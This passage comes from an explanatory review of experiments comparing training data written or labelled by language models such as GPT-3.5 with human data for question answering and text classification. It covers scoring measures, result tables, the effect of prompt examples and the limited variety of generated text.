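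A freely written answer can be correct without matching the gold answer word for word, so the team used two measures of similarity. BLEU comes from machine translation and counts shared word sequences. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the system's answers that also occur in the gold answers, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B is a penalty for answers that are shorter than the gold ones. The result is usually multiplied by 100. BLEU pools the counts over the whole test set, but short answers still cause trouble. If the gold answer is "Sanyo Shinkansen" and the student writes "It is the Sanyo Shinkansen", two of its five words match, as does one of its four two-word sequences, and nothing longer does. The answer is correct but drags the score down.

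BLEU also misses paraphrases. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

Their alternative, BERTScore, compares meanings approximately. It uses BERT to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, then compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each token in the system's answer, BERTScore finds the highest similarity to any token in the gold answer. The average of these values is the precision P. The recall R is calculated the same way, starting from the gold tokens. The final score is 2PR / (P + R).

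Suppose the gold answer has two tokens and the system's answer has three, one of them unnecessary. If the best matches for the three tokens are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, P is 0.73. If both gold tokens have a best match of 0.9, R is 0.9 and the score is 0.81. The unnecessary token lowers the score, but far less than it would under BLEU.

Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range because even unrelated sentences can score fairly high. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the average score b of random sentence pairs and rescaling each result to (score − b) / (1 − b). Takahashi and colleagues wrote their own implementation and don't mention rescaling. Without fine-tuning, their student model had a BERTScore of 0.601 and a BLEU of 0, so 0.601 is a more useful baseline for their BERTScore results than 0.

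BERTScore can also be too lenient. The answer "2 hours and 12 minutes" would score highly even though it is the wrong travel time, because it differs from the gold answer in only one number. Zhang and colleagues validated the measure on translations and image captions, where one wrong word is usually less serious than in a factual answer.

### What changed the score

The table gives BERTScore and BLEU for each of the twelve students trained on generated pairs.

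| Source of passages | One pair, zero-shot | One pair, one-shot | Three pairs, zero-shot | Three pairs, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.697 / 0.02 | 0.738 / 0.11 | 0.713 / 0.38 | 0.747 / 1.25 |
| Wikipedia | 0.713 / 0.03 | 0.775 / 0.09 | 0.706 / 0.23 | 0.838 / 1.66 |
| JSQuAD | 0.724 / 1.55 | 0.863 / 4.83 | 0.740 / 1.85 | 0.889 / 6.77 |

The student trained on human pairs scored 0.899 on BERTScore and 5.64 on BLEU.

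Adding one example to the prompt raised BERTScore in all six comparisons, by 0.034 to 0.149 and by 0.093 on average. Asking for three pairs instead of one raised it by only 0.021 on average. For Wikipedia passages, asking for three pairs raised the score by 0.063 with an example in the prompt, the largest gain, but lowered it by 0.007 without one. Using JSQuAD passages instead of news passages added 0.080 on average. Using them instead of random Wikipedia articles added 0.046, although JSQuAD passages also come from Wikipedia.

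These averages don't show how strongly the example and the choice of passages interacted. With one pair per passage, adding an example to the news prompt raised the score by 0.041, and switching from news to JSQuAD passages without an example raised it by only 0.027. Doing both raised it by 0.166, more than twice the sum of the separate gains.

One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 wrote long, polite sentences whenever it had no example. Every zero-shot student would then have learned a style unlike JSQuAD's short answers, whatever passages it trained on. The printed example does not fit this explanation well, since its answer is also a full sentence. But the team printed only one example and did not state whether it was used for all three sources. If the JSQuAD prompt had an example in JSQuAD's style, some of the apparent benefit of JSQuAD passages came from the example.

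The judges saw no answers from the zero-shot students, so it is unclear how much the example made the students more accurate and how much it only made their answers look more like the gold ones. The difference matters to a company that wants correct answers, though perhaps not to one that will score its system by exact matching.

The effect of asking for three pairs per passage is also hard to interpret, because it triples the training data, from 6,000 items to 18,000 for 6,000 passages. To test whether several questions about the same passage are useful in themselves, the team would have needed a third dataset with one pair from each of 18,000 passages. That was feasible for news and Wikipedia, where passages are plentiful. The result does support the narrower advice that a team with a fixed number of passages should ask for more than one pair from each. It is unknown whether five or ten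 would be better still.

The same goes for the number of examples. Takahashi and colleagues stopped at one because of GPT-3.5's input length limit, which current models do not have. Because the first example can teach a model the format, the gain from adding it is a poor guide to the gain from adding a second.

### Testing the claim of parity

Training on the best generated dataset gave a BERTScore within 0.010 of that from training on the human one. The generated dataset produced 97% of the human dataset's improvement over the baseline of 0.601. Four experts in language processing or linguistics then judged answers to 500 of the test questions. The table adds a 95% confidence interval to each result, calculated as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/500), where p is the share of correct answers.

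| Source of the answers | Judged correct | 95% interval | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on human pairs | 38.4% | 34.1% to 42.7% | 0.899 |
| Student trained on generated pairs, JSQuAD passages | 45.4% | 41.0% to 49.8% | 0.889 |
| Student trained on generated pairs, Wikipedia passages | 16.6% | 13.3% to 19.9% | 0.838 |
| JSQuAD's gold answers | 90.4% | 87.8% to 93.0% | – |

The generated pairs lead the human ones by 7.0 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 13.1, so the lead is probably real but could be anything from negligible to large. The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. If both student models answered the same 500 questions, as seems likely, a question-by-question comparison would probably give a narrower interval, but the team reported only totals. The interval also leaves out random variation between training runs, which can easily move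 a score by a point or more.

The third row appears in Takahashi's slides but not in the paper. It used the same teacher, number of examples and number of pairs per passage as the second row, but different passages, and the share of correct answers fell from 45.4% to 16.6%. BERTScore fell by only 0.051, and it ranks the human and generated datasets in the opposite order from the judges.

Random Wikipedia articles may have worked so badly because the first 300 characters of an article usually define its subject, while JSQuAD's paragraphs come from anywhere in unusually good articles. Training on questions about opening definitions may not prepare a student model for questions about train times. Takahashi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a team could easily do so by sampling paragraphs from the middle of well-linked articles.

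The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 could replace the people who wrote the questions and answers, but it relied on passages that Kurihara and colleagues had already chosen. This may not matter to a company that wants to answer questions about its own manuals, because it already has the right passages. A team that wants a general question-answering system for a language without a dataset like JSQuAD is in a worse position, closer to the 16.6%. Later papers tend to omit this qualification. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), for instance, cites the experiment as a case where generated data matched human data but does not mention the passages.

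The team may also have used the test questions to choose its settings. For each dataset, they searched up to 270 combinations of batch size, learning rate, number of training rounds and two LoRA settings, and kept the model with the highest BERTScore. They name no separate development set for this, although JSQuAD has one. If they used the test questions, all the scores are somewhat too high, and the comparison favours the generated data because it sets the best of twelve generated datasets against a single human one. Choosing settings this way could not plausibly explain gaps of 0.1 between cells of the grid, but it could matter for a gap of 0.010.

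The most serious doubt is about the student models. Kurihara and colleagues trained a small BERT model on JSQuAD's human pairs, and it matched the gold answer exactly on 87.9% of the test questions, about the same as people (87.3%). BERT has an easier task, because it only has to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of data should get far more than 38.4% right. The judges accepted 90.4% of the gold answers, so they were not unreasonably strict.

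The amount of human data is unlikely to be the cause. Takahashi and colleagues do not give the number of human pairs they used, but Kurihara and colleagues found that their model did almost as well with half the training set. Something else, perhaps the base model or the fine-tuning method, kept the student from benefiting fully from the human pairs. A better student might benefit more from the human pairs than from the generated ones, or do equally well with both. However, the test questions came from the same project as the human training pairs, which should have helped the student trained on those pairs, and it still scored lower than the one trained on generated pairs.

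### Answers in the wrong format

A small project by four Georgia Tech students reached the opposite result for reading comprehension in the same year. In *Efficacy of machine-generated annotations*, Gulati, Verma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 label data for two tasks, then trained BERT on either those labels or human ones. The first task was to identify which of five computer science conferences had published a paper, given its title. The second was to answer a sample of 2,500 questions from SQuAD. GPT-3.5 wrote only the answers, not the questions.

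| Task and measure | GPT-3.5 directly | BERT trained on human labels | BERT trained on GPT-3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles (weighted F1) | 78.25% | 82.8% | 79.5% |
| SQuAD questions (accuracy) | 39.54% | 48.99% | 33.62% |

BERT scored only 3.3 points lower on the titles when trained on GPT-3.5's labels instead of human ones, and GPT-3.5's labels cost 0.12% as much. It got 296 of the 374 test titles right with GPT-3.5's labels and 308 with human labels, a difference that could be chance. However, BERT did pick up GPT-3.5's biases. GPT-3.5 recognised 33 of the 56 papers from the World Wide Web conference, while BERT recognised 37 when trained on GPT-3.5's labels and 44 when trained on human labels. The bias went the other way for the 63 papers on databases. GPT-3.5 recognised 52 of them, and BERT recognised 50 with GPT-3.5's labels and 43 with human labels.

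On SQuAD, the student trained on GPT-3.5's answers scored 15.4 points lower than the one trained on human answers, partly because of overtraining. The GPT-3.5-trained student reached 38.52% after three rounds and fell to 33.62% after the fourth, the result Gulati and colleagues report. The student trained on human answers did best after the fourth round. If each student had stopped at its best round, the gap would have been 10.5 points.

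Much of the rest probably came from the format of the answers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold answer exactly. Gulati and colleagues looked at GPT-3.5's mistakes and found that many had one extra word or were formatted differently. They then rescored the training answers, accepting any with a BLEU score of at least 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and 70.80% counted as correct, compared with about 40% under exact matching. The threshold is crude, since an answer that shares half its words with the gold one can still be wrong, but roughly half of the apparent errors seem to have been near misses.

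Such near misses are harmless to a person reading the answer, but they harm training because BERT learns from the answer's position in the passage. If the passage contains "in 1987", the gold answer is "1987" and the teacher answers "in 1987", BERT learns to start one word too early. A teacher that adds a preposition to one date will probably add it to most dates, so the error is systematic. If the teacher rephrases the answer, the passage has no matching position and the item is unusable, which may be why the set of GPT-3.5 answers had only 2,366 items.

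Gulati and colleagues did not rescore their students with BLEU, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain under a more tolerant measure. They attribute the loss to question answering being more complex than classification. That may be part of the reason, but the contrast with the Japanese experiment makes format the more likely explanation. GPT-3.5 did poorly in their test, where an extra word lowered the score, but well in the Japanese one, where a student trained on its pairs could answer in any form and human judges ignored style.

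To avoid these errors, a team can tell the teacher model to copy the shortest sufficient answer from the passage word for word, show it one example of the right length, and have a program reject any answer that the passage does not contain. These steps don't check whether the answer is right, but they remove the kind of error that Gulati and colleagues found most easily.

### When the model also invents the passage

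In both experiments so far, the teacher worked from texts that people had written. In *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators*, Lee, Pujara and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 only one example from a human dataset and asked it to write five more in the same format with different content. When a task paired questions with passages, GPT-3.5 had to invent the passages too. New items then served as the examples for the next requests, until the generated dataset was the same size as the human one.

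Because each item is modelled on the last, the items can drift away from the original example. The team tried four ways of choosing the next example: a random item, the item least like the previous example, the item most like it, or every new item in turn. They called the last the tree method, because the requests branch out from the first example and stay only a few steps away from it. It gave the best results on tests from the original dataset. On a set of riddles, some later batches of data lowered accuracy under the first two methods, while accuracy rose steadily under the other two. Accuracy was rising under all four by the end, so more generated items generally helped, but less reliably when they strayed from the first example.

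The table compares the accuracy of students (RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT) trained on equal numbers of human items and tree-method items. All were tested on questions from the human dataset.

| Task | Items | Human data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical problems, two options (PIQA) | 14,113 | 80.95% | 68.35% |
| Common sense, five options (CommonsenseQA) | 8,500 | 68.17% | 48.50% |
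| Riddles, five options (RiddleSense) | 3,510 | 56.48% | 42.26% |
| Yes-or-no questions with a passage (BoolQ) | 9,427 | 85.62% | 69.66% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 670 | 87.14% | 85.71% |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 450 | 55.20% | 61.60% |

On the first four tasks, which had thousands of human-written items, generated data scored 12 to 20 points lower than the same amount of human-written data. On tasks where people had written only a few hundred items, it scored about as well or better. The 16-point gap on BoolQ, where the passages were invented, fits the evidence from Japan that the source of the passages matters a great deal. But the generated datasets were very cheap. With the tree method, none cost more than $4.20, and the 14,113 items for PIQA cost $3.97.

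Lee and colleagues emphasise the results of different tests, called out-of-distribution tests, in which they trained a student on one dataset and tested it on another of the same type, for instance training on common-sense questions and testing on riddles. These tests are closer to practice, where users' questions seldom match the training data exactly. The student trained on tree-method data beat the one trained on human data in eight of ten such tests, and its average lead over all ten was 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues report larger figures, up to 17.5%, because they give relative differences and use the best of the four methods for each test.

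A human dataset has peculiarities, such as favourite topics and turns of phrase, and a student that learns them does well on that dataset and worse elsewhere. This would explain why human data won when the student was tested on the dataset it trained on and lost when it was tested on another. Several of the generated data's wins mean little, though, because the students trained on human data did about as well as guessing. In the tests between StrategyQA and CREAK, two sets of yes-or-no questions, those students got 49.27% and 48.69%. Students trained on three of the four generated datasets also got 49.27% in the same test as the first, so all the students with that score were probably giving the same answer to every question. The gains between the two biomedical datasets are more convincing, from 56.20% to 66.00% and from 67.14% to 81.42%, but those human datasets had only 450 and 670 items.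 Among the larger datasets, the tree method gained 1.8 points when the student trained on BoolQ and lost 1.4 when it trained on CommonsenseQA.

### Comparisons since 2025

More recent experiments use stronger models, and most use real documents. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, built a system that answers questions about the manual of a Samsung television. They compared 534 crowdsourced questions with 416 question-answer pairs that a model had written about the same sections of the manual. The crowdsourced questions had no human answers, so Llama-3-8B wrote the answers and the team corrected them by hand or with GPT-4o. The experiment therefore compares human and model writers only on the questions. The student model was also Llama-3-8B.

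Three linguistics students judged Llama-3's answers to 100 questions written by people, half of them from a much messier collection of forum posts. After fine-tuning on crowdsourced questions, the model gave 69 or 70 good answers, depending on the method of correction. It gave 78 after fine-tuning on questions from GPT-4o and 82 after fine-tuning on its own. Without any fine-tuning it gave 75, so training on the crowdsourced questions seems to have made it slightly worse. With only 100 test questions, however, the margin of error on these differences is about 12 points either way.

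The human questions were shorter and more varied. Of all their two-word sequences, 34.5% were distinct, compared with about 27% in the generated questions. Variety usually helps training data, but Lewis and colleagues suspect it hurt here because a few hundred items may be too few to learn from varied questions. If they are right, the advantage of generated questions would shrink as the dataset grows, but they did not test larger datasets.

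In an experiment with IBM's technical support documents, *Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks* (2025) compares 1,400 human-written pairs from the TechQA dataset with more than 50,000 that the small model Mistral-7B wrote about 11,960 documents. The human pairs were expensive because five professional annotators and a Linux administrator trained for two weeks before they started. When a model trained on the pairs was given the relevant document, the human pairs led to better answers than the generated ones. When it had to answer without the document, the generated pairs generally led to better answers. With Mistral-7B as the trained model, BERTScore was 0.858 for generated pairs and 0.836 for human ones, and BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.172 for generated pairs and 0.083 for human ones.

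Coverage probably explains this result. A student model that answers from memory must have seen the facts in training, and 50,000 pairs contain far more facts than 1,400. A student that can read the document needs to learn what a good answer looks like, and people who knew the subject wrote better examples. Most systems that answer questions about documents retrieve the document first, so the human pairs would be the better choice for them, at least when the alternative is pairs generated by a model as weak as Mistral-7B.

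In *AirQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about AI research papers, 1,000 generated examples trained a student model about as well as 400 human-written ones. The student averaged 15.24% without training, 19.98% after training on the human examples, and 19.74% after training on the generated ones. A person took 20 minutes to write an example and the automatic system took 20 seconds, so the human set took about 133 hours and the generated set about five and a half. With equal numbers of examples, the human set would presumably have produced the higher score. Nearly all of the improvement from either set was on questions that require finding the right paper. Scores on the other kinds of question changed by less than 2.5 points.

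Generated pairs are usually more useful after filtering, as *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) concludes for reading comprehension. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) show in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* how much filtering and the prompt can affect the results. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two difficult crowd-written datasets, DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation. The instructions given to the crowd workers produced few valid questions. Prompts written from scratch did little better at first, with 25% of questions valid for DROP and 37.5% for CondaQA in samples of 16.

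The team then refined the prompts further and had the model write eight questions for each passage, keeping the first that passed a series of checks, each made by another request to the model. In larger samples, 88.7% of the DROP questions and 72.8% of the CondaQA questions were valid. Showing the model examples of nine types of reasoning and asking for a question of each type helped greatly with DROP, but a similar list for CondaQA sharply reduced the share of valid questions. So although an example helped a lot in the Japanese experiment, examples may not help with other kinds of questions.

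Gill and colleagues were interested in tests rather than training data, and they found a drawback that validity checks don't reveal. The generated versions were easier for language models than the human ones, and the models ranked differently on the two versions. NLP researchers who compared the edited passages generally preferred the generated edits because they followed the guidelines more closely, which Gill and colleagues attribute to the edits' simplicity. This is another reason to have people write the gold set, since a generated one may overestimate a student's performance on hard questions.

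## Labelling existing text or writing new text to train a classifier

A language model can help train a text classifier by labelling texts that people wrote or by writing new texts to fit each label. Three papers from 2022 and 2023 tested one or both methods. Labelling real text usually produced a better classifier. Writing new text worked better when there were dozens of classes, but worked badly when the label depended on tone, as with sarcasm. These papers used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 found some of the same weaknesses in newer models.

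### Three ways to use GPT-3

Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, used GPT-3 to produce training data for BERT in three ways. In one, GPT-3 labelled existing text. The prompt was "Choose the sentiment of the given text from Positive and Negative", followed by up to ten labelled snippets, such as "a feast for the eyes" (positive), and then the snippet to be labelled.

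To write new text, the team chose the label first. One prompt asked for 20 different positive film reviews of at most 20 words each and included the same kind of examples. Writing text this way was very cheap because each request returned 20 items.

The third procedure added outside knowledge from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The team looked up names connected with film and asked GPT-3 to write a positive or negative review that mentioned one of them.

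They also tried relation classification, where the student model has to identify how two names in a sentence are related. To create the training data, GPT-3 first listed pairs of names with a given relation, such as the United States and Chester Alan Arthur for "head of government", and then wrote a sentence about each pair. In another version, the pairs came from Wikidata.

### Two classes and 64 classes

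The sentiment task used SST2, a dataset of short texts from film reviews. The human costs are estimates based on interviews with linguists and professional annotators.

| Training data for SST2 | Items | Cost | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts, GPT-3 labels | 3,000 | $11.31 | 87.75% |
| Real texts, GPT-3 labels | 6,000 | $22.63 | 89.29% |
| Texts written by GPT-3 | 3,000 | $0.91 | 73.81% |
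| Texts written by GPT-3 | 6,000 | $1.83 | 76.55% |
| Texts written with Wikidata | 3,000 | $7.18 | 68.04% |
| Texts written with Wikidata | 6,000 | $14.37 | 71.51% |
| Real texts, human labels | 3,000 | $221–300 | 88.47% |
| Real texts, human labels | 67,349 | $4,800–6,700 | 93.52% |

When the training sets were the same size, GPT-3's labels were about as good as human ones. The 0.72-point gap is well within the margin of error for 1,821 test items, about 1.5 points either way. GPT-3 also labelled the test set directly and got 95.77% right, more than any student, so probably almost all its training labels were correct and the students mainly lacked data. GPT-3 could have labelled all 67,349 training texts for about $254, the price of 3,000 human labels, but the team did not try this.

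Having the model write new texts cost a twelfth as much as having it label existing ones, but the classifiers trained on the new texts were much weaker. Building the texts around names from Wikidata made the classifiers worse still. Ding and colleagues point out that most names carry no sentiment and that many SST2 texts contain no names, so the reviews built around names were unlike the test texts.

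The results on relations were very different. The dataset, FewRel, has 64 relations in this version, and the table gives macro-F1.

| Training data for FewRel | Items | Cost | Student's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sentences, GPT-3 labels (best of five prompts) | 384 | $25.40 | 0.18% |
| Written by GPT-3, one example | 12,800 | $30.58 | 44.11% |
| Written with Wikidata, one example | 12,800 | $17.16 | 40.02% |
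| Written by GPT-3, five examples | 12,800 | $99.35 | 67.71% |
| Written with Wikidata, five examples | 12,800 | $88.91 | 57.98% |
| Real sentences, human labels | 704 | $101–200 | 34.22% |
| Real sentences, human labels | 12,800 | $1,828–3,584 | 84.95% |
| Real sentences, human labels | 35,840 | $6,400–10,000 | 87.34% |

At matched size, human data beat GPT-3's best written data by 17 points. At roughly matched cost, written data beat human data by 33.

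The number of classes matters because a labelling prompt has to cover all of them. Ding and colleagues listed all 64 relations with one example of each, because GPT-3's length limit and their budget allowed no more. Each label cost about 7 cents, 18 times as much as on SST2. A writing prompt covers only one relation, so its length doesn't depend on how many there are. Writing is also easier for the model. It can write an example from one fact, such as who heads a country's government, but to label a sentence it has to distinguish between similar relations, such as "location" and "located on terrain feature". ChatGPT, which the team used as a cheaper substitute for GPT-3, identified the relation in only 29.8% of the test sentences.

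Even so, bad labels don't fully explain an F1 near zero. A student model that gave every sentence the same relation would label all the sentences with that relation correctly, but only 1/64 of its labels would be right. Its F1 would be 2 × (1/64) / (1 + 1/64), or 3.1%, for that relation and zero for the other 63, which averages to 0.05%. Three of the five students trained on GPT-3's labels scored exactly 0.05%, so they had probably learned nothing. They made three passes over 384 sentences, six per relation. The students trained on written data also made three passes, but over 33 times as many sentences.

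In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) trained a version of BERT to assign 64 labels to patents. With 165 real patents, its F1 (pooled over all labels) was 0.120, and adding generated texts raised it to 0.702. But repeating the 165 patents until the training set was equally large raised F1 to 0.678, so nearly all the apparent benefit of the generated texts came from longer training. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, the classifier trained on 704 human labels may also have had too little training, so the 33-point lead for writing new text at matched cost is probably too large.

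Results on two more tasks fit the team's advice to label existing text when there are few classes and write new text when there are many. In the first, the student had to find opinions about laptops and mark them as positive, negative or neutral. Labelling gave an F1 of 50.26%, and writing gave at most 29.83%. In the second, the student had to find names of 14 types in texts about AI. Labelling 100 sentences gave an F1 of 23.08%, writing 1,500 gave 42.63%, and writing 3,000 with names from Wikidata gave the best result, 47.22%. The Wikidata names helped because names were what the student had to learn.

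Current models accept far longer prompts and follow them better, so a good teacher model should now be able to handle 64 classes. Cost is still a concern to some extent, because a long list of definitions and examples makes every request longer.

### How examples change the data

Ding and colleagues varied the number of shots while keeping the number of items fixed. The table shows the accuracy of student models trained on 6,000 SST2 items.

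| Procedure | No examples | Two examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 87.31% | 89.07% | 89.29% |
| Writing | 80.15% | 79.24% | 76.55% |
| Writing with Wikidata | 76.66% | 77.32% | 71.51% |

Adding two examples to the prompt improved labelling by almost two points, and adding eight more improved it by almost nothing. The examples also made the prompts longer, which raised the cost of 6,000 labels from $3.65 with no examples to $22.63 with ten. The same $22.63 would have bought about 37,000 labels without examples.

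Giving GPT-3 ten examples did harm when it was writing new text, because it copied their style. With no examples, it wrote full reviews that praised a film's acting, music and plot. With five, it wrote "a real crowd-pleaser", which gives a student model much less to learn from. Many of SST2's training texts are similar fragments cut from longer sentences, but its test texts are whole sentences, so imitating the training examples made the generated data less like the test data.

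On FewRel, with 12,800 items, increasing the number of examples per relation from one to five raised the student's F1 from 44.11% to 67.71%, and from 40.02% to 57.98% with Wikidata. The examples were full sentences that often only implied the relation. With no examples, GPT-3 wrote "The Dallas Airport is a transport hub that serves the city of Dallas." The relation is called "place served by transport hub", so a student could learn to rely on the words "transport hub" and fail on real sentences that lack them. With five examples, GPT-3 wrote longer sentences that expressed the relation less directly.

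Examples in the prompt therefore help when they resemble the texts the student model will process in use, as the one-shot gain in Japanese question answering also suggests. A team should choose examples with that resemblance and read some of the output before paying for thousands of items.

### Writing questions of a given type

In *FABRICATOR*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2023) present a free software toolkit of the same name for generating training data. To demonstrate it, they used GPT-3.5 to recreate TREC-6, a dataset that sorts questions into six types according to the answer they ask for, such as a person, a place or a number. For each type, every prompt included three real questions, chosen at random from the same eight. In a separate experiment, GPT-3.5 labelled the real questions instead. The table gives the accuracy of BERT models trained on the data, averaged over five training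 runs.

| Training data | 50 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions, human labels | 42.7% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 97.1% (about 3,000) |
| Questions written by GPT-3.5 | 27.5% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 62.6% (10,000) |
| Real questions, GPT-3.5 labels | 39.8% | 79.3% | 80.8% | 82.4% |

Training on 10,000 generated questions gave much worse results than training on 500 real ones. Increasing the number of generated questions from 500 to 10,000 added only 6.4 points, so generating more would not have closed the gap at any reasonable price. Classifiers trained on real questions labelled by GPT-3.5 scored about 20 points higher than those trained on generated questions. Six classes are evidently few enough for labelling existing questions to work better than generating new ones.

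Golde and colleagues note that they did not tune the prompt and that they generated equal numbers of each question type, while the real questions are unevenly distributed. This difference in distribution seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. GPT-3.5 may also have applied the types differently from the people who defined them, which would be a systematic error, or its questions may have been too similar to one another.

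The team then varied the number of examples, with 500 generated questions each time. The student scored 30.2% without examples, 43.0% with two real questions per type, and between 56.0% and 58.3% with four per type, depending on how many went into each prompt. Results with eight or 16 ranged from 52.8% to 64.0% with no clear pattern, so going beyond four did not reliably help.

Labelling was more erratic. With four real questions per type available, the student classifier scored 86.6% with three of them shown to GPT-3.5 and 69.8% with all four. One more example is unlikely to explain a 17-point drop. The scores are averaged over five training runs, which evens out chance in the student's training. But the team seems to have produced only one set of labels per setting, so the average would not even out chance in the labelling. Anyone comparing two prompts should label the data more than once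 with each before trusting a difference.

### Subjective tasks

Writing new text works for some two-class tasks and fails for others, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) suspected that it depends on how subjective the task is. They had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 texts per label for ten tasks, then trained BERT on either these texts or the same number of real ones.

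The zero-shot version first gave GPT-3.5 a role, such as a reviewer on the film site IMDB, then asked for a text with a given label and length. After every ten short texts, or every long one, another prompt asked for more diversity. In the few-shot version, each request also included a few real texts, drawn at random from a tenth of the real training data, and told GPT-3.5 to imitate them without rewriting them.

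To rank the tasks by subjectivity, the team showed pairs of them to 54 Mechanical Turk workers and asked which task was more objective, meaning that clear features of the text determine the label without personal interpretation. This gave 540 judgements, about 12 for each of the 45 possible pairs. The team ordered the tasks by the majority view on each pair and ranked tasks as equal where these views formed a circle.

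The table gives macro-F1, averaged over three runs. The first four tasks are the ones that the workers considered least subjective.

| Task | Real data | Zero-shot data | Few-shot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Relations (four of those in FewRel) | 98.6% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| Film reviews | 87.6% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Spam text messages | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Emotions on Reddit | 93.7% | 72.7% | 81.9% |
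| Irony in tweets | 72.2% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Emotions in tweets | 77.7% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |
| Sentiment in financial news | 83.2% | 48.2% | 70.6% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |

Zero-shot data lowered the student's score by an average of 5.5 points on the four more objective tasks and 27.4 points on the other six. Including examples in the prompt reduced these losses to about 4 and 11 points. Two other teachers, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, produced much the same pattern on six of the tasks.

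Another possible reason, besides subjectivity, is that the real data contains clues that the generated data lacks. Li and colleagues also had crowd workers label a sample from each task, and on humour the workers agreed little more than they would by chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06). Yet a student trained on real data got 97% of the humour labels right, so it must have used clues that the workers did not. In the sarcasm dataset, all the sarcastic headlines come from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and all the others from HuffPost, so a student can do well by learning to tell the two publications apart. Asking GPT-3.5 for a sarcastic headline does not prompt it to reproduce their house styles, so part of the loss on this task comes from its failure to imitate the two publications.

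The crowd's judgements are also an unreliable measure of subjectivity. Even on news topics, the workers' agreement (alpha) was only 0.51, which suggests that some were careless. Financial news ranked as highly subjective, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it requires specialist vocabulary, and people who don't know the terms will disagree even if the task isn't subjective.

Irony is the exception, because few-shot data beat real data by 9.3 points. Li and colleagues suggest this is because language models are good at creative writing. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the zero-shot ironic tweets, which GPT-3.5 wrote without real tweets as examples, did worse than real ones.

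The few-shot results somewhat overstate the method's usefulness. Each prompt contained only a few examples, but the pool they came from could be large. For humour it held 16,000 labelled texts, and a team with that many could train a classifier on them directly. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the pool alone, and on seven of the ten tasks these did better than classifiers trained on the texts generated from it. Adding the generated texts to the pool raised macro-F1 by between 1.4 and 13.9 points on all five tasks where the pool alone gave less than 80%, but did not raise it on any task where the pool alone gave more than 90%.

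These results concern only writing new text. A 2026 comparison on hostile TikTok comments tests current models on a different problem, labelling real texts for a subjective task.

### Why generated texts are too much alike

Li and colleagues' own explanation for the losses is that GPT-3.5's texts were not varied enough. They converted each text into a vector and calculated distances between vectors. With N texts and a distance d(i, j) between texts i and j, their two measures are in essence

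remote clique score = average over i of the mean of d(i, j) over all other texts j

Chamfer score = average over i of the smallest d(i, j) over all other texts j

A training set of 1,000 texts could cover 500 very different subjects, with two almost identical texts on each. Its remote clique score would be high because most pairs of texts are far apart, but its Chamfer score would be close to zero because every text has a near-copy. The student would learn almost nothing from half of the texts.

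Real texts were generally the most varied, followed by few-shot and then zero-shot texts. The drop in the Chamfer score from real to zero-shot texts was significantly larger on the six subjective tasks than on the other four. This fits the students' results, but it is only a correlation across ten tasks, and the subjective datasets could differ from the others in other ways, such as the use of two newspapers for the sarcasm labels.

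Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, traced part of the problem to instruction tuning. They compared the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B with the base version, without this training. Each model wrote 500 messages for a dataset of 20 online discussion groups and chose the group for each message itself. The base model covered 19 groups and the tuned model 14. A team can easily fix this gap by naming the group in the prompt, as one does with class labels. Gaps within a class are harder to fix because there is no complete list of, for example, the ways to be sarcastic.

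The base model's texts were more varied than the tuned model's but contained more mistakes, so Zhu and colleagues had the tuned model correct them one by one. On school maths problems, a small student model scored 17.8% when trained on the tuned model's problems, about 22.4% when trained on the base model's and 29.8% when trained on the corrected ones. This is better evidence that variety matters than a correlation would be, because the task and the student model stayed the same.

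Spam and ordinary emails that GPT-4o wrote in separate requests had an average similarity of 0.574. Assigning it different personas to increase variety barely changed this (0.580), but asking for several emails in one response lowered it to 0.363, close to the base model's 0.350. Even so, Zhu and colleagues found that the prompting methods did not meaningfully improve the models trained on the emails.

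*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that they repeated both themselves and one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes any two answers to the same question look alike. After allowing for this, they still found some excess similarity, but they also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

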